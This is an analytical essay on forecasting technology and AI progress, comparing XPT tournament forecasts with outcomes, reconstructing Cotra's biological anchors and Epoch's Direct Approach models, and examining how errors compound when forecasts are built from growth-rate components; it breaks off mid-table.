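Forecasters in the XPT made the opposite mistake with two younger technologies: green hydrogen, which is made from water with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide (CO₂) from the air. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' 2022 forecasts with the outcomes.

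| | Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, dollars per kg | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| Direct air capture, million tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Both the experts and the superforecasters were too optimistic, the experts more so. The experts' hydrogen forecast was less than half the actual cost, and their air capture forecast was 60 times too high. The superforecasters' air capture forecast was off by a factor of 32, or five doublings.

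Deployment errors of that size would cause large errors in cost forecasts. If each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by 20%, and production doubles five fewer times than expected, cost will be about three times the forecast. A forecaster can therefore know the right learning rate and still be far too optimistic about a technology's cost.

It is unclear whether this explains the hydrogen forecasts. The cost of green hydrogen also depends on the price of electricity and on how many hours a year the equipment runs, and the medians don't show which factor forecasters misjudged. Another difficulty is that electrolysers, the machines that split the water, come in several designs, and experience with one design or in one country may or may not lower costs for other designs or in other countries. In *The structure of technological learning*, different reasonable assumptions about this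 gave materially different cost projections, even with the same learning rate.

New technologies also have short histories from which to estimate a trend. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines MIT's *Technology Review*, which did poorly at predicting breakthrough technologies. It suggests the magazine probably relied too much on scientific advances, and that technologies already improving rapidly might be better candidates for breakthroughs.

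### One S-curve after another

People who know what drives a trend often know what could stop it. Gambhir (2021) says that shortages of materials and fundamental limits on efficiency could end a learning curve. But a long exponential may be a series of S-curves, as in Ge and colleagues' model of AI capability, so a trend can outlast its original driver.

Suppose one technology raises performance tenfold over five years before it levels off, and a second then does the same. Performance rises 100-fold in ten years, or about 58% a year. A forecaster who knows only the first technology will judge its limit correctly but predict a tenfold rise, which is too low by a factor of ten. Such errors are easy to make because forecasters can already see the limit, while the technology that overcomes it may not exist yet.

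The reasons for a technology's growth can also change, as they have for renewables such as solar power. According to IEA director Fatih Birol, quoted by Solarserver, governments long supported renewables mainly because of environmental concerns. Falling costs then made renewables competitive in many markets, and the main driver now is the wish to import less fuel. A forecaster who considered only environmental policy would have missed the effects of falling costs and the wish to import less fuel.

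However, the next technology may not arrive on time. If the second technology in the example is five years late, performance after ten years has risen only tenfold, and a forecast that extended the trend is too high by a factor of ten. People who defend trend extrapolation also tend to remember the trends that continued. Farmer and Lafond offer better evidence because they tested many technologies in the same way. They found that trends sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Computing has even improved faster than exponentially over very long periods.

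Some limits apply to the outcome itself, so no replacement can remove them. Solar panels generated just over 8% of the world's electricity in 2025. Three more doublings would bring that share to about two-thirds, and a fourth is impossible because it would exceed 100%. Solar generation could still double a fourth time, but only if total electricity use also grew.

A forecaster who knows one driver therefore has to estimate how long it will last and how likely a replacement is by then. Someone who gives the second technology in the example a 60% chance of arriving on time should put about 60% on a 100-fold rise and 40% on a tenfold rise, because a narrow range around 40-fold would miss both.

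### When forecasts err low and when they err high

Forecasters have most clearly underestimated progress in solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which are mass-produced and were already improving quickly. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic. Forecasters have overestimated progress in technologies that had barely begun to spread or that need large, complicated projects. According to Farmer and Lafond, US forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In 2025, the IEA cut its growth outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter because of policy changes, supply bottlenecks and rising costs (*Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*).

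Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030 fit this division. The models predict lower costs than the experts do for modular technologies, which consist of many small standard units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If the models are right, experts are still too pessimistic about modular technologies and too optimistic about less modular ones.

This division is based on a few technologies, several of which attracted attention because their forecasts were so wrong. But it makes sense if the feedback between deployment and cost is the deciding factor. Forecasts tend to be too low once that feedback has started, because people expect it to fade sooner than it does. They tend to be too high before it starts, because people count on growth that buyers and public money may not yet be able to support.

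## Do forecasters' views of the parts of AI progress fit their view of the whole?

Solar forecasters recorded what they expected for cost or deployment, but rarely how they thought one would affect the other. The XPT provides better evidence for AI, because its participants forecast three of the trends behind AI progress and, separately, the result. When researchers put the superforecasters' component forecasts into two models, the models gave a 35% and a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. Superforecasters gave 3.75% when asked directly. The gap could mean that they failed to combine the growth curves, but the models did the combining, and the superforecasters may have disagreed with the models' other assumptions.

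### The tournament and its questions

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants revised their forecasts over four stages with the help of a team. Each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones. For questions that nobody can check for decades, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

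*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Three questions covered the inputs to AI progress:

- How much will the computation for the largest AI experiment cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050?
- What will be the lowest price of a billion operations per second on a widely used processor in those years?
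- By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, have improved over an early model called AlexNet by the end of 2024 and 2030?

For each question, participants gave a median and four other percentiles. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered these questions. No more than seven of the experts specialised in AI, so the expert figures below combine answers from experts in all fields.

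### From component forecasts to a date

Cotra's 2020 model, known as biological anchors, works in three steps.

1. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the algorithms of 2020. Her estimate is a wide probability distribution, which she bases on biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime.
2. She projects how much effective compute a developer could afford in each year t:

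   affordable(t) = spending(t) · operations per dollar(t) · algorithmic gain since 2020(t)

3. The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution that lies at or below the affordable amount.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute kept the first step and replaced the inputs to the second. They calculated doubling times from the group's median forecasts for two separate years, assuming steady exponential growth between them. For spending, the median was $35 million in 2024 and the doubling time was 8.4 years, which corresponds to about $300 million in 2050.

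| | Superforecasters' median | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025, revised in 2022) |
| Price of computation halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $1 billion (2025) |
| Spending doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Computation required halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years |
| **Chance that developers can afford the computation** | | |
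| by 2030 | 3% | 8% |
| by 2050 | 20% | 46% |
| by 2100 | 60% | 78% |

Spending growth accounts for more of the difference in outputs than any other input, followed by the price of computation. At the superforecasters' rates for those two inputs, a developer could buy about 12 times as much computation after ten years, compared with 256 times as much at Cotra's rates. The superforecasters expect faster algorithmic progress than Cotra does, but this makes up for only part of the gap.

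The questions didn't quite match the model's inputs. Superforecasters forecast the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for large companies paying a half or a third as much. The ImageNet question covered six years of progress on one narrow task, but the model's input is a rate for 2025 to 2100 on a much broader task. Slowing the superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.7 to allow for the broader task did not significantly change the model's output.

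Hadshar also ran the model with all three trends set to the group's 5th or 95th percentile. The most favourable combination gave a 32% chance by 2050 and the least favourable 7%. Hadshar treats this as a 90% range, but it should cover more than 90% unless errors about the three trends are correlated. Uncertainty about the trends can't explain the gap, because even the least favourable inputs give a higher chance by 2050 than the 3.75% that superforecasters gave for 2070.

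### The same exercise with a second model

In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) repeated the comparison using the Direct Approach, a model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. It also estimates when developers could afford enough computation, but it bases the amount required on scaling laws rather than biology. Scaling laws are the regular patterns by which language models improve with more training.

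Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's figures for current spending, spending growth and algorithmic progress. The XPT's hardware question did not match any input, so Hadshar kept Epoch AI's hardware assumptions. The outputs below are averages of five runs, which varied slightly.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million | $60 million | $60 million |
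| Growth in spending a year | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| Algorithmic gain a year | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| **Median year of transformative AI** | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| **Chance by 2050** | 38% | 49% | 70% |
| **Chance by 2070** | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| **Chance by 2100** | 66% | 74% | 80% |

One passage in the post gives the model's results for 2070 as 35% and 46%, but the tables and the rest of the text support 53% and 65%. The post also gives two versions of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress. The forecasters' ranges lie entirely below the higher version, 2.2 to 5.6 times a year, but the experts' range slightly overlaps the lower version, which appears in the table.

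In Cotra's model, experts' component forecasts led to similar results to superforecasters', except that the experts' most favourable inputs gave 51% by 2050, compared with 32% for superforecasters. In the Direct Approach, experts' component forecasts gave 65% by 2070, about four times the 16% that experts gave when asked directly. Superforecasters' component forecasts gave 14 times their direct answer.

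### Did the forecasters fail to combine the curves?

Exponential growth bias would produce this pattern, because people who underestimate how much trends multiply would make direct forecasts lower than their forecasts of the separate trends imply. The Swiss students in Schonger and Sele's experiment made this kind of error when they judged an epidemic policy.

But the students' answers differed by simple subtraction, whereas the XPT comparison depends on a model that the participants never endorsed. Judging by their comments during the tournament, Hadshar thinks they would probably have rejected Cotra's assumptions. The most important assumption is how much computation transformative AI requires, which the XPT did not ask about. Someone who expects it to take far more than Cotra does could accept all the component forecasts and still give a low probability. If the requirement were low enough,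 the superforecasters' inputs would be compatible with transformative AI arriving very soon.

A forecaster may also doubt that affordable computation is enough. Write A for "developers can afford the computation by 2070" and T for "transformative AI by 2070". Then

P(T) = P(A) · P(T given A) + P(not A) · P(T given not A)

If T can't happen without A, a forecaster who puts P(A) at 35% and P(T) at 3.75% is coherent as long as they put P(T given A) at about 11%. If P(A) were the Direct Approach's 53%, P(T given A) would have to be 7%. For experts, it would have to be 25%. Nobody asked participants for P(T given A), so we can't tell whether they held such views.

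The word "transformative" also means different things on the two sides of the comparison. Cotra means software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution, and her model estimates only when someone could afford to train it. Epoch AI's model estimates when AI will reach human-level performance on a transformative task. In the survey that produced the 3.75%, the term meant that world GDP in one year exceeded 115% of its earlier peak. If growth continued at 15%, the world economy would double every five years. A system could meet Epoch AI's definition long before it raised world GDP that much, or without ever doing so.

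Participants also answered other direct questions about powerful AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians.

| Direct question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of "advanced AI" (tournament) | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2050 (tournament) | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| The same by 2100 (tournament) | 74.8% | 85% |
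| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 25% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.75% | 16% |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that passes four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

On some of these questions the gap disappears or reverses. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and their inputs to Cotra's model gave 20% for that year. They expected advanced AI by 2060, earlier than the median year from either model. The experts' 45.5% for Bostrom is also close to the 49% from the Direct Approach. These matches may be coincidences, because a philosopher's statement is not the same event as affordable computation, and the Direct Approach gave superforecasters 38% by 2050,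 not 20%. But we can't infer from the 3.75% alone that superforecasters failed to combine their views of the parts, since comparing Cotra's model with the Bostrom question instead would have made them look coherent.

The questions also had partly different respondents. The survey medians come from 78 superforecasters and 58 or 59 experts, many more than answered the component questions. Hadshar found that using component forecasts only from people who also completed the survey gave nearly the same outputs. That doesn't show what those people would have answered directly, because the 3.75% is still the median of all 78 superforecasters.

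Researchers could test the skill of combining curves on its own by asking each person to forecast spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, as well as the effective compute of the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of the other three, so the test would involve no disputed threshold or economic forecast. The XPT did not include a question about effective compute.

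### Answers that contradict each other without any model

Some inconsistencies are clear without a model. In the survey, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but only a 3% chance that world GDP would pass the same 115% mark by 2100. The second event includes the first, so it can't be less likely. Experts' forecasts were inconsistent in the same way, at 16% and 10%, as were those of the 23 AI specialists among them, at 15% and 5%.

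If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because the medians would have been in the right order if everyone had put the chance by 2100 at least as high as the chance by 2070. The superforecasters' discrepancy is small enough to have come from careless rounding, but the experts' is harder to dismiss. Perhaps the label "transformative AI" made fast growth seem more plausible than a bare question about GDP did.

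The AGI answers have a similar problem. About 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain much of the gap. The statement came without a probability scale, and people may use "agree" loosely, or they may have had a weaker notion of AGI in mind when they read it.

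None of these questions required participants to combine growth curves, so the survey answers, which participants gave alone and without incentives, contain errors of several percentage points that have other causes. When the true probability is small, errors of that size can considerably change a ratio such as 35% to 3.75%, but they are too small to eliminate the difference between the two figures.

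### What the forecasters wrote about interactions

The team rationales are more direct evidence of how participants thought. In them, some forecasters considered how the trends affect each other and expected progress in one to reduce another.

Several teams argued that cheaper computation and better algorithms would hold spending down. Hadshar quotes one team that expected these improvements to offset the growing size and complexity of models after 2030, and costs to level off or even fall. Another suggested that companies might be reaching diminishing returns, so that "declining hardware costs mostly offset the desire for bigger models".

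Whether the argument works depends on how much more computation developers buy when it gets cheaper. If the price of effective compute halves, a developer who wants to train one particular system spends half as much. But if the lower price leads developers to buy three times as much effective compute, spending rises by 50%. Spending falls only if purchases grow by a smaller factor than the price falls. The teams that predicted a plateau seem to have assumed that a model's size and complexity grow regardless of price, so savings would reduce spending.

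The group's medians didn't go quite that far. At the superforecasters' rates for hardware and algorithms, the cost of training a system to a fixed standard would fall by about 45% a year. Their median forecast still had spending rising by 9% a year, so the group's forecasts implied that developers would buy almost twice as much effective compute each year as the year before.

Other rationales described limits. One team extrapolated an earlier, very fast trend in spending to $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies. That was a good reason to reject the trend, but not to expect spending to stay near its level at the time. More data had already suggested a doubling time of about six months, rather than the 3.6 months in the analysis that made the fast trend famous. Another team expected a shortage of training text to keep models small in the near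 term, and concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

Most low forecasts of spending apparently came from a simpler method, which was to multiply the cost of current projects by a modest factor. Some teams believed that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Those who forecast more spending started from the budgets of large companies or the cost of projects such as the Manhattan Project, and expected spending to approach those levels. They pointed to competition between rich companies and to the money that useful AI would earn.

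Teams disagreed about how computation and algorithms interact. One thought developers would work harder on efficiency as available computation began to limit models. Another expected less work on efficiency because of the recent focus on very large models. Forecasters at or below the median for algorithmic progress generally assumed it would slow, so they damped the trend in this one component before combining it with others. Those who continued the past trend ended up above the median.

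Poor data also contributed, a problem that multiplying the trends correctly would not have fixed. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters on the hardware question had used faulty figures. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices worse than those chip makers had already achieved.

### What spending has done since

The superforecasters' median spending forecast for 2024, $35 million, was probably too low from the start. Hadshar notes that OpenAI had already spent more than that on training GPT-4 by August 2022, two months before the tournament closed, if Epoch AI's estimate of $50 million is right. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of operations per dollar was also outside the superforecasters' 90% range for 2024.

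The recent growth rates in the table below come from *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, except the rate for spending. Dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in hardware efficiency gives spending growth of about 3.6-fold a year, if hardware efficiency is a fair measure of computation per dollar.

| Growth a year | Superforecasters' medians | Estimates from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
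| Spending on the largest training run | 1.09 times | about 3.6 times |
| Computation per dollar | 1.18 times | 1.37 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.54 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | about 2 times | 15 times |

Computation became cheaper and algorithms improved, as the teams expected, but developers spent far more instead of less. Any savings have therefore been much too small so far to offset the demand for larger training runs. Cheaper computation may have caused the extra spending, but competition and investors' enthusiasm could have raised it anyway.

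All three component forecasts are below the recent rates. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 60% of the gap in effective compute, algorithms for a third and hardware for the rest. Even a perfect combination of the superforecasters' component forecasts would have been much too low.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the superforecasters, because their rates for spending and hardware are averages from 2024 to 2050. They may have expected fast growth at first and very little later, which a single doubling time can't show. Their algorithmic forecast was also for image recognition, while the recent estimate is for language models. But a later slowdown is unlikely to explain their low spending forecast. If spending had grown 3.6-fold a year from GPT-4's $50 million, it would have passed their 2050 median of $300 million by early 2024.

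## Is it better to forecast the parts or the whole?

Splitting a forecast into parts doesn't correct a bad forecast of one part, such as the superforecasters' low forecast of spending. Splitting is more likely to help when the forecaster knows the parts better than the whole, and when errors in the parts cancel. The best-documented case is Cotra's biological anchors model. The closest thing to a direct test comes from Britain, where people forecast the same epidemic both in parts and as a whole.

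### What splitting gains and what it risks

Someone who forecasts a total directly can forget one of its drivers without anyone noticing, which is harder to do with a written-out formula. Tom Davidson's model of AI progress, from the foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplies the quality of training software, the computation a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. A critic who expects less spending can change only that number. Hadshar could run the XPT forecasts through Cotra's model only because Cotra had published the model's parts and not just the resulting date.

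A forecast built from parts includes only the drivers its author thought of. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, both Cotra and Davidson left out the length of training runs. A developer can use more computation by running the same chips for longer. Anyone who extrapolated the total computation used in training would have captured this without thinking about it.

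A formula can also leave out routes to an outcome. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that Cotra's model ignored the chance of a new approach to AI that would make its calculations irrelevant. Suppose deep learning has a 30% chance of producing AGI by some date, and an independent new approach has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 44%, so even a perfect model of deep learning alone would give too low an estimate. The retrospective argues that no such approach has appeared so far, so this omission isn't why Cotra's predicted date was too late.

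In experiments on estimating unfamiliar quantities, MacGregor and Armstrong found that multiplying estimates of the parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates worse for other quantities (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994). Effective compute a decade from now is certainly extreme and uncertain, but participants in these experiments did not have to project growth rates, whose errors build up over time. Armstrong's later work with Collopy and Yokum suggests that forecasting the parts also helps when a series is driven by conflicting forces that are not apparent from its past trend.

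### How errors in growth rates add up

Suppose a forecast multiplies four components, and the growth rate of each is wrong by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, which is about the difference between growing 2-fold and 2.5-fold a year. After ten years, each component is wrong by a factor of 10. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 10,000.

Independent errors partly cancel. If each rate is as likely to be too high as too low, there are 16 equally likely combinations. In six of them the errors cancel completely, in eight they leave an error of two orders of magnitude, and in the remaining two they leave the full four. The typical error, measured as the root mean square, is two orders of magnitude. More generally,

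typical error after t years = s · t · √(n · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ))

where n is the number of components, s is the typical yearly error in each and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the four components would typically be wrong by 3.2 orders of magnitude.

A direct forecast depends on only one growth rate. If that rate is also off by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, the forecast is off by a factor of 10 after ten years, which is much less than the typical error from four parts. To match that accuracy, someone who splits the forecast into four parts must know each growth rate twice as precisely if the errors are independent, and four times as precisely if they all go in the same direction.

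Errors are likely to be correlated across components. A forecaster who expects trends to fade will probably damp every component, as the XPT medians suggest. The components themselves may also be linked. If algorithmic gains depend on the scale of training, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates, someone who underestimates growth in computing will tend to underestimate algorithmic progress too.

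The error in one component can also outweigh the errors in all the others. If one growth rate is typically wrong by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year and three others by 0.05 each, and the errors are independent, the total error after ten years is typically 3.1 orders of magnitude. Knowing the other three rates perfectly would reduce that only to 3.0.

### Cotra's forecast of 2020

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's growth rates with later figures from Epoch AI. It relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's by adding feedback from AI to AI research. According to Epoch AI's figures, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew 3-fold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year.

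The retrospective says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. This is probably a mistake, since 3.6 is also Epoch AI's figure for computation alone. According to Hadshar, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending would double every two years between 2025 and 2040. Under these assumptions, computation would grow 1.9-fold a year. With the 30% a year that the retrospective gives for her algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow only about 2.4-fold a year.

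A rough calculation supports the lower figure. The retrospective estimates that AGI would need about twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. The table shows how long that increase would take from 2020 at different growth rates.

| Growth rates | Effective compute a year | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 times | 31 | 2051 |
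| Cotra's, with Epoch AI's rate for computation | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch AI's rate for algorithms | 5.6 times | 16 | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Growth of 2.4-fold a year reaches the target almost exactly at Cotra's published median of 2050, while 3.6-fold growth would have reached it around 2042. The match deserves limited weight, because Cotra used a wide distribution of possible targets, and her spending rate applies only from 2025, by which time she assumed a training run would already cost $1 billion. The table is more useful for showing how much each input matters than for reconstructing her model.

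Algorithmic progress was a larger source of error than computation, though not by much. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for about 56% of the gap between 2.4-fold and 10.7-fold growth. The retrospective attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress and describes Cotra and Davidson as fairly close on spending and the price of computation. According to it, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. In the table, that correction removes 15 of the 19 years, but correcting computation alone removes 13. Whichever correction is made first saves the most time, because the growth rate is still slow. Some of the shortfall in computation may come from comparing Cotra's rates for after 2025 with earlier growth.

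The retrospective reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers for growth rates. That date is an average over several scenarios, some of which assume a slowdown. In Crox's recalculation, the same numbers only moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute required by almost four orders of magnitude, reasoning that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. So the compute requirement mattered at least as much as the growth rates, and it depends on an estimate of automation that is hard to check.

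It is also too early to say that Cotra's date was wrong. AGI has not arrived, and the retrospective compares her 2050s forecast with current opinion, which it places between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Later data have, however, contradicted her growth rates.

### Why the algorithmic rate was too low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main components of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took about 44 times less computation than in 2012. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

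Cotra then lowered this rate. She argued that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test like image recognition, but not for a transformative system that did not yet exist. Such a system might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She settled on a halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the biological anchor.

Her adjustment explains only about 30% of the gap between her rate and Epoch AI's, again on a logarithmic scale. Without it, effective compute would have grown about 3.1-fold a year and covered the twelve orders of magnitude around 2044. The rest of the gap arose because the image-recognition record was a poor guide to frontier language models. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Researchers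 have already made most of the available gains on easy tasks.

Cotra reasonably expected progress on a broad, difficult task to be slower than on a narrow test, but it turned out to be faster. A forecaster who estimated the date directly would not have needed this argument, but critics would have had nothing specific to correct.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress still disagree

The threefold rate used to correct Cotra is uncertain too. Hadshar cites an Epoch AI analysis from December 2022 in which the computation required halved every nine months, equivalent to 2.5-fold progress a year. Together, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* give a range of about twofold to sixfold. The growth of computation is less disputed, but Epoch AI's dashboard gives fivefold growth for frontier language models, not 3.6-fold.

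Keeping computation at 3.6-fold shows what the disagreement about algorithms does to a forecast.

| Algorithmic gain a year | Effective compute a year | Years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 18 |
| 2 times | 7.2 times | 14 |
| 3 times | 10.8 times | 12 |
| 6 times | 21.6 times | 9 |

After ten years, forecasts based on twofold and sixfold progress a year would differ by a factor of 59,000, but their dates for when effective compute reaches the target differ by only five years. An error in a growth rate looks much larger when people forecast a quantity than when they forecast a date, particularly if growth is fast. Schonger and Sele found much the same when they asked students how long an epidemic would take to reach a million cases instead of how many cases there would be.

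Better data may not resolve the disagreement, because these studies don't all measure the same thing. Progress depends on the task, and possibly on the scale of training.

### Two routes to the same epidemic forecast

In the British study by Bosse and colleagues, participants could forecast weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths directly, or forecast the reproduction number R and have software calculate cases and deaths from it. The software showed them its estimate of R, which they could adjust for up to four weeks ahead. It then simulated infections and converted them into reported cases, allowing for incubation and reporting delays. It calculated deaths using a fixed ratio of deaths to cases and a fixed delay, both estimated from the previous four weeks.

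This method is appealing because people forecast the process they have views about, such as the effect of ending restrictions, while a computer calculates the compounding. The table compares the two methods' forecasts two weeks ahead. Scores are relative to the European Forecast Hub's ensemble of models, so a score below 1 is better than the ensemble.

| | Direct forecast | Forecast through R |
|---|---|---|
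| Cases, raw numbers | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Cases, logarithmic score | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Deaths, raw numbers | 0.89 | 2.10 |
| Deaths, logarithmic score | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Cases inside the 50% range | 31% | 46% |
| Deaths inside the 50% range | 54% | 15% |

For cases, neither route was clearly better. Forecasts through R were higher, especially around the July peak, which worsened their score on raw numbers but not on the logarithmic scale. For deaths, forecasting through R roughly doubled the error, with forecasts too high in June and July and too low in August.

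The error probably came from the link between cases and deaths. The ratio of deaths to cases was changing that summer, but the software kept it constant. Participants could preview the cases that their R implied, but not the deaths, and they could not change the ratio. Someone forecasting deaths directly could at least notice from the latest numbers that the old relationship no longer held. Bosse and colleagues suggest feeding people's direct forecasts of cases into the software's model of deaths, which would show how much of the error came from that model and how much from R.

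The test was small, with only six people forecasting through R in a typical week, about half as many as forecast directly. The study's authors made 22% of all the human forecasts. Most participants who used both methods did about equally well with either on cases, but did worse through R on deaths. Using R for cases tended to help better forecasters and hurt weaker ones, but the effect was small.

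The preview also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because participants may have adjusted R until the curve of cases looked right, in which case they were forecasting cases directly. The two screens also had different starting values. The direct one repeated the last week's number, while the other showed an estimate of R, which usually implies that cases will grow or shrink. The study therefore can't show that people judge R as well as they judge cases, but it does show that a reasonable forecast of a part can produce a bad forecast of the whole when the rule connecting them is wrong and the forecaster can't see the result.

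### Ranges, sensitivity and cross-checks

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the answer changes. Cotra encouraged it by giving readers tools to try their own numbers, but according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

The ranges people try matter as much as the method. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, mainly on Moore's law continuing, and noted briefly that her algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three and a half years. In the rough twelve-order calculation, that range moves the date only from about 2048 to 2054, so a forecaster who tested it would conclude that algorithms hardly mattered. But Epoch AI's figure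 of threefold progress a year means a halving about every seven and a half months. Even the fastest rate in the older research Cotra consulted, a halving every 13 months, would have given a date of about 2042.

A sensitivity analysis should therefore include rates well outside the forecaster's preferred range, especially for the component they have studied least. Cotra had said which component that was, but identifying a weak input doesn't help much if the model then treats it as nearly fixed.

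In a related criticism, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times of prices and algorithms, instead of distributions that change over time. Suppose a forecaster thinks algorithms are equally likely to improve 2-fold or 4.5-fold a year. The middle rate on a logarithmic scale is 3-fold, which gives a gain of about 59,000-fold in ten years. The two possible rates give gains of about 1,000-fold and 3.4 million-fold, with an average of 1.7 million-fold. The single rate gives a sensible middle value but doesn't show the 3,300-fold difference between the two cases.

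Combining ranges for separate components also requires an assumption about how their errors are correlated. Treating the errors as independent makes the range for the product narrower, because a high value of one component is often offset by a low value of another. If spending, computing and algorithms all rise or fall with investors' enthusiasm, their errors offset each other less than assumed, and the range is too narrow. Forecasters who don't know the correlation can calculate the range twice, once with independent errors and once with errors that move together, and see whether the difference matters.

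A direct forecast of the whole provides a separate check on the product of the component forecasts. If the two disagree, the forecaster has to find out why and should not assume that either is right. In Recchia and colleagues' survey, lay people's direct forecasts of deaths were better than the product of their component forecasts, but experts' were not.

Averaging the two kinds of forecast can also help, provided they don't share errors. If two independent forecasts are each typically wrong by one order of magnitude, their average on a logarithmic scale is typically wrong by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Bosse and colleagues found some support for this in Britain, where they combined direct forecasts with forecasts derived from predictions of the reproduction number, R. When scored on a logarithmic scale, the combination beat either set alone, even for deaths, where the R-based forecasts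 were poor. When scored on raw numbers, it usually did worse than the direct forecasts because it included some very high R-based forecasts made around the peak.

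## How do forecasters judge AI progress that speeds itself up?

Forecasters can predict AI progress from its components only if they can estimate each component's growth rate separately. That may not be possible once AI systems do part of the research that improves AI, because better algorithms then produce more capable systems, which do more research and find still better algorithms. If this effect is strong enough, growth speeds itself up.

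Forecasts of AI progress that speeds itself up are hard to score. One small survey covered this loop directly, but its questions run until 2029. The other evidence comes from models of the loop and from how forecasters changed their minds in November 2026, when METR reported that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

### What shorter doublings do to a forecast

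Suppose capability first doubles in seven months, as METR's time horizon did over several years, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

7 · (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 70 · (1 − 0.9^n) months

| Doublings | Total growth | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | The same, but never under 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8-fold | 21 months | 19 months | 19 months |
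| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 70 months | 46 months | 46 months |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 140 months | 61 months | 76 months |
| 30 | about 1 billion-fold | 210 months | 67 months | 106 months |

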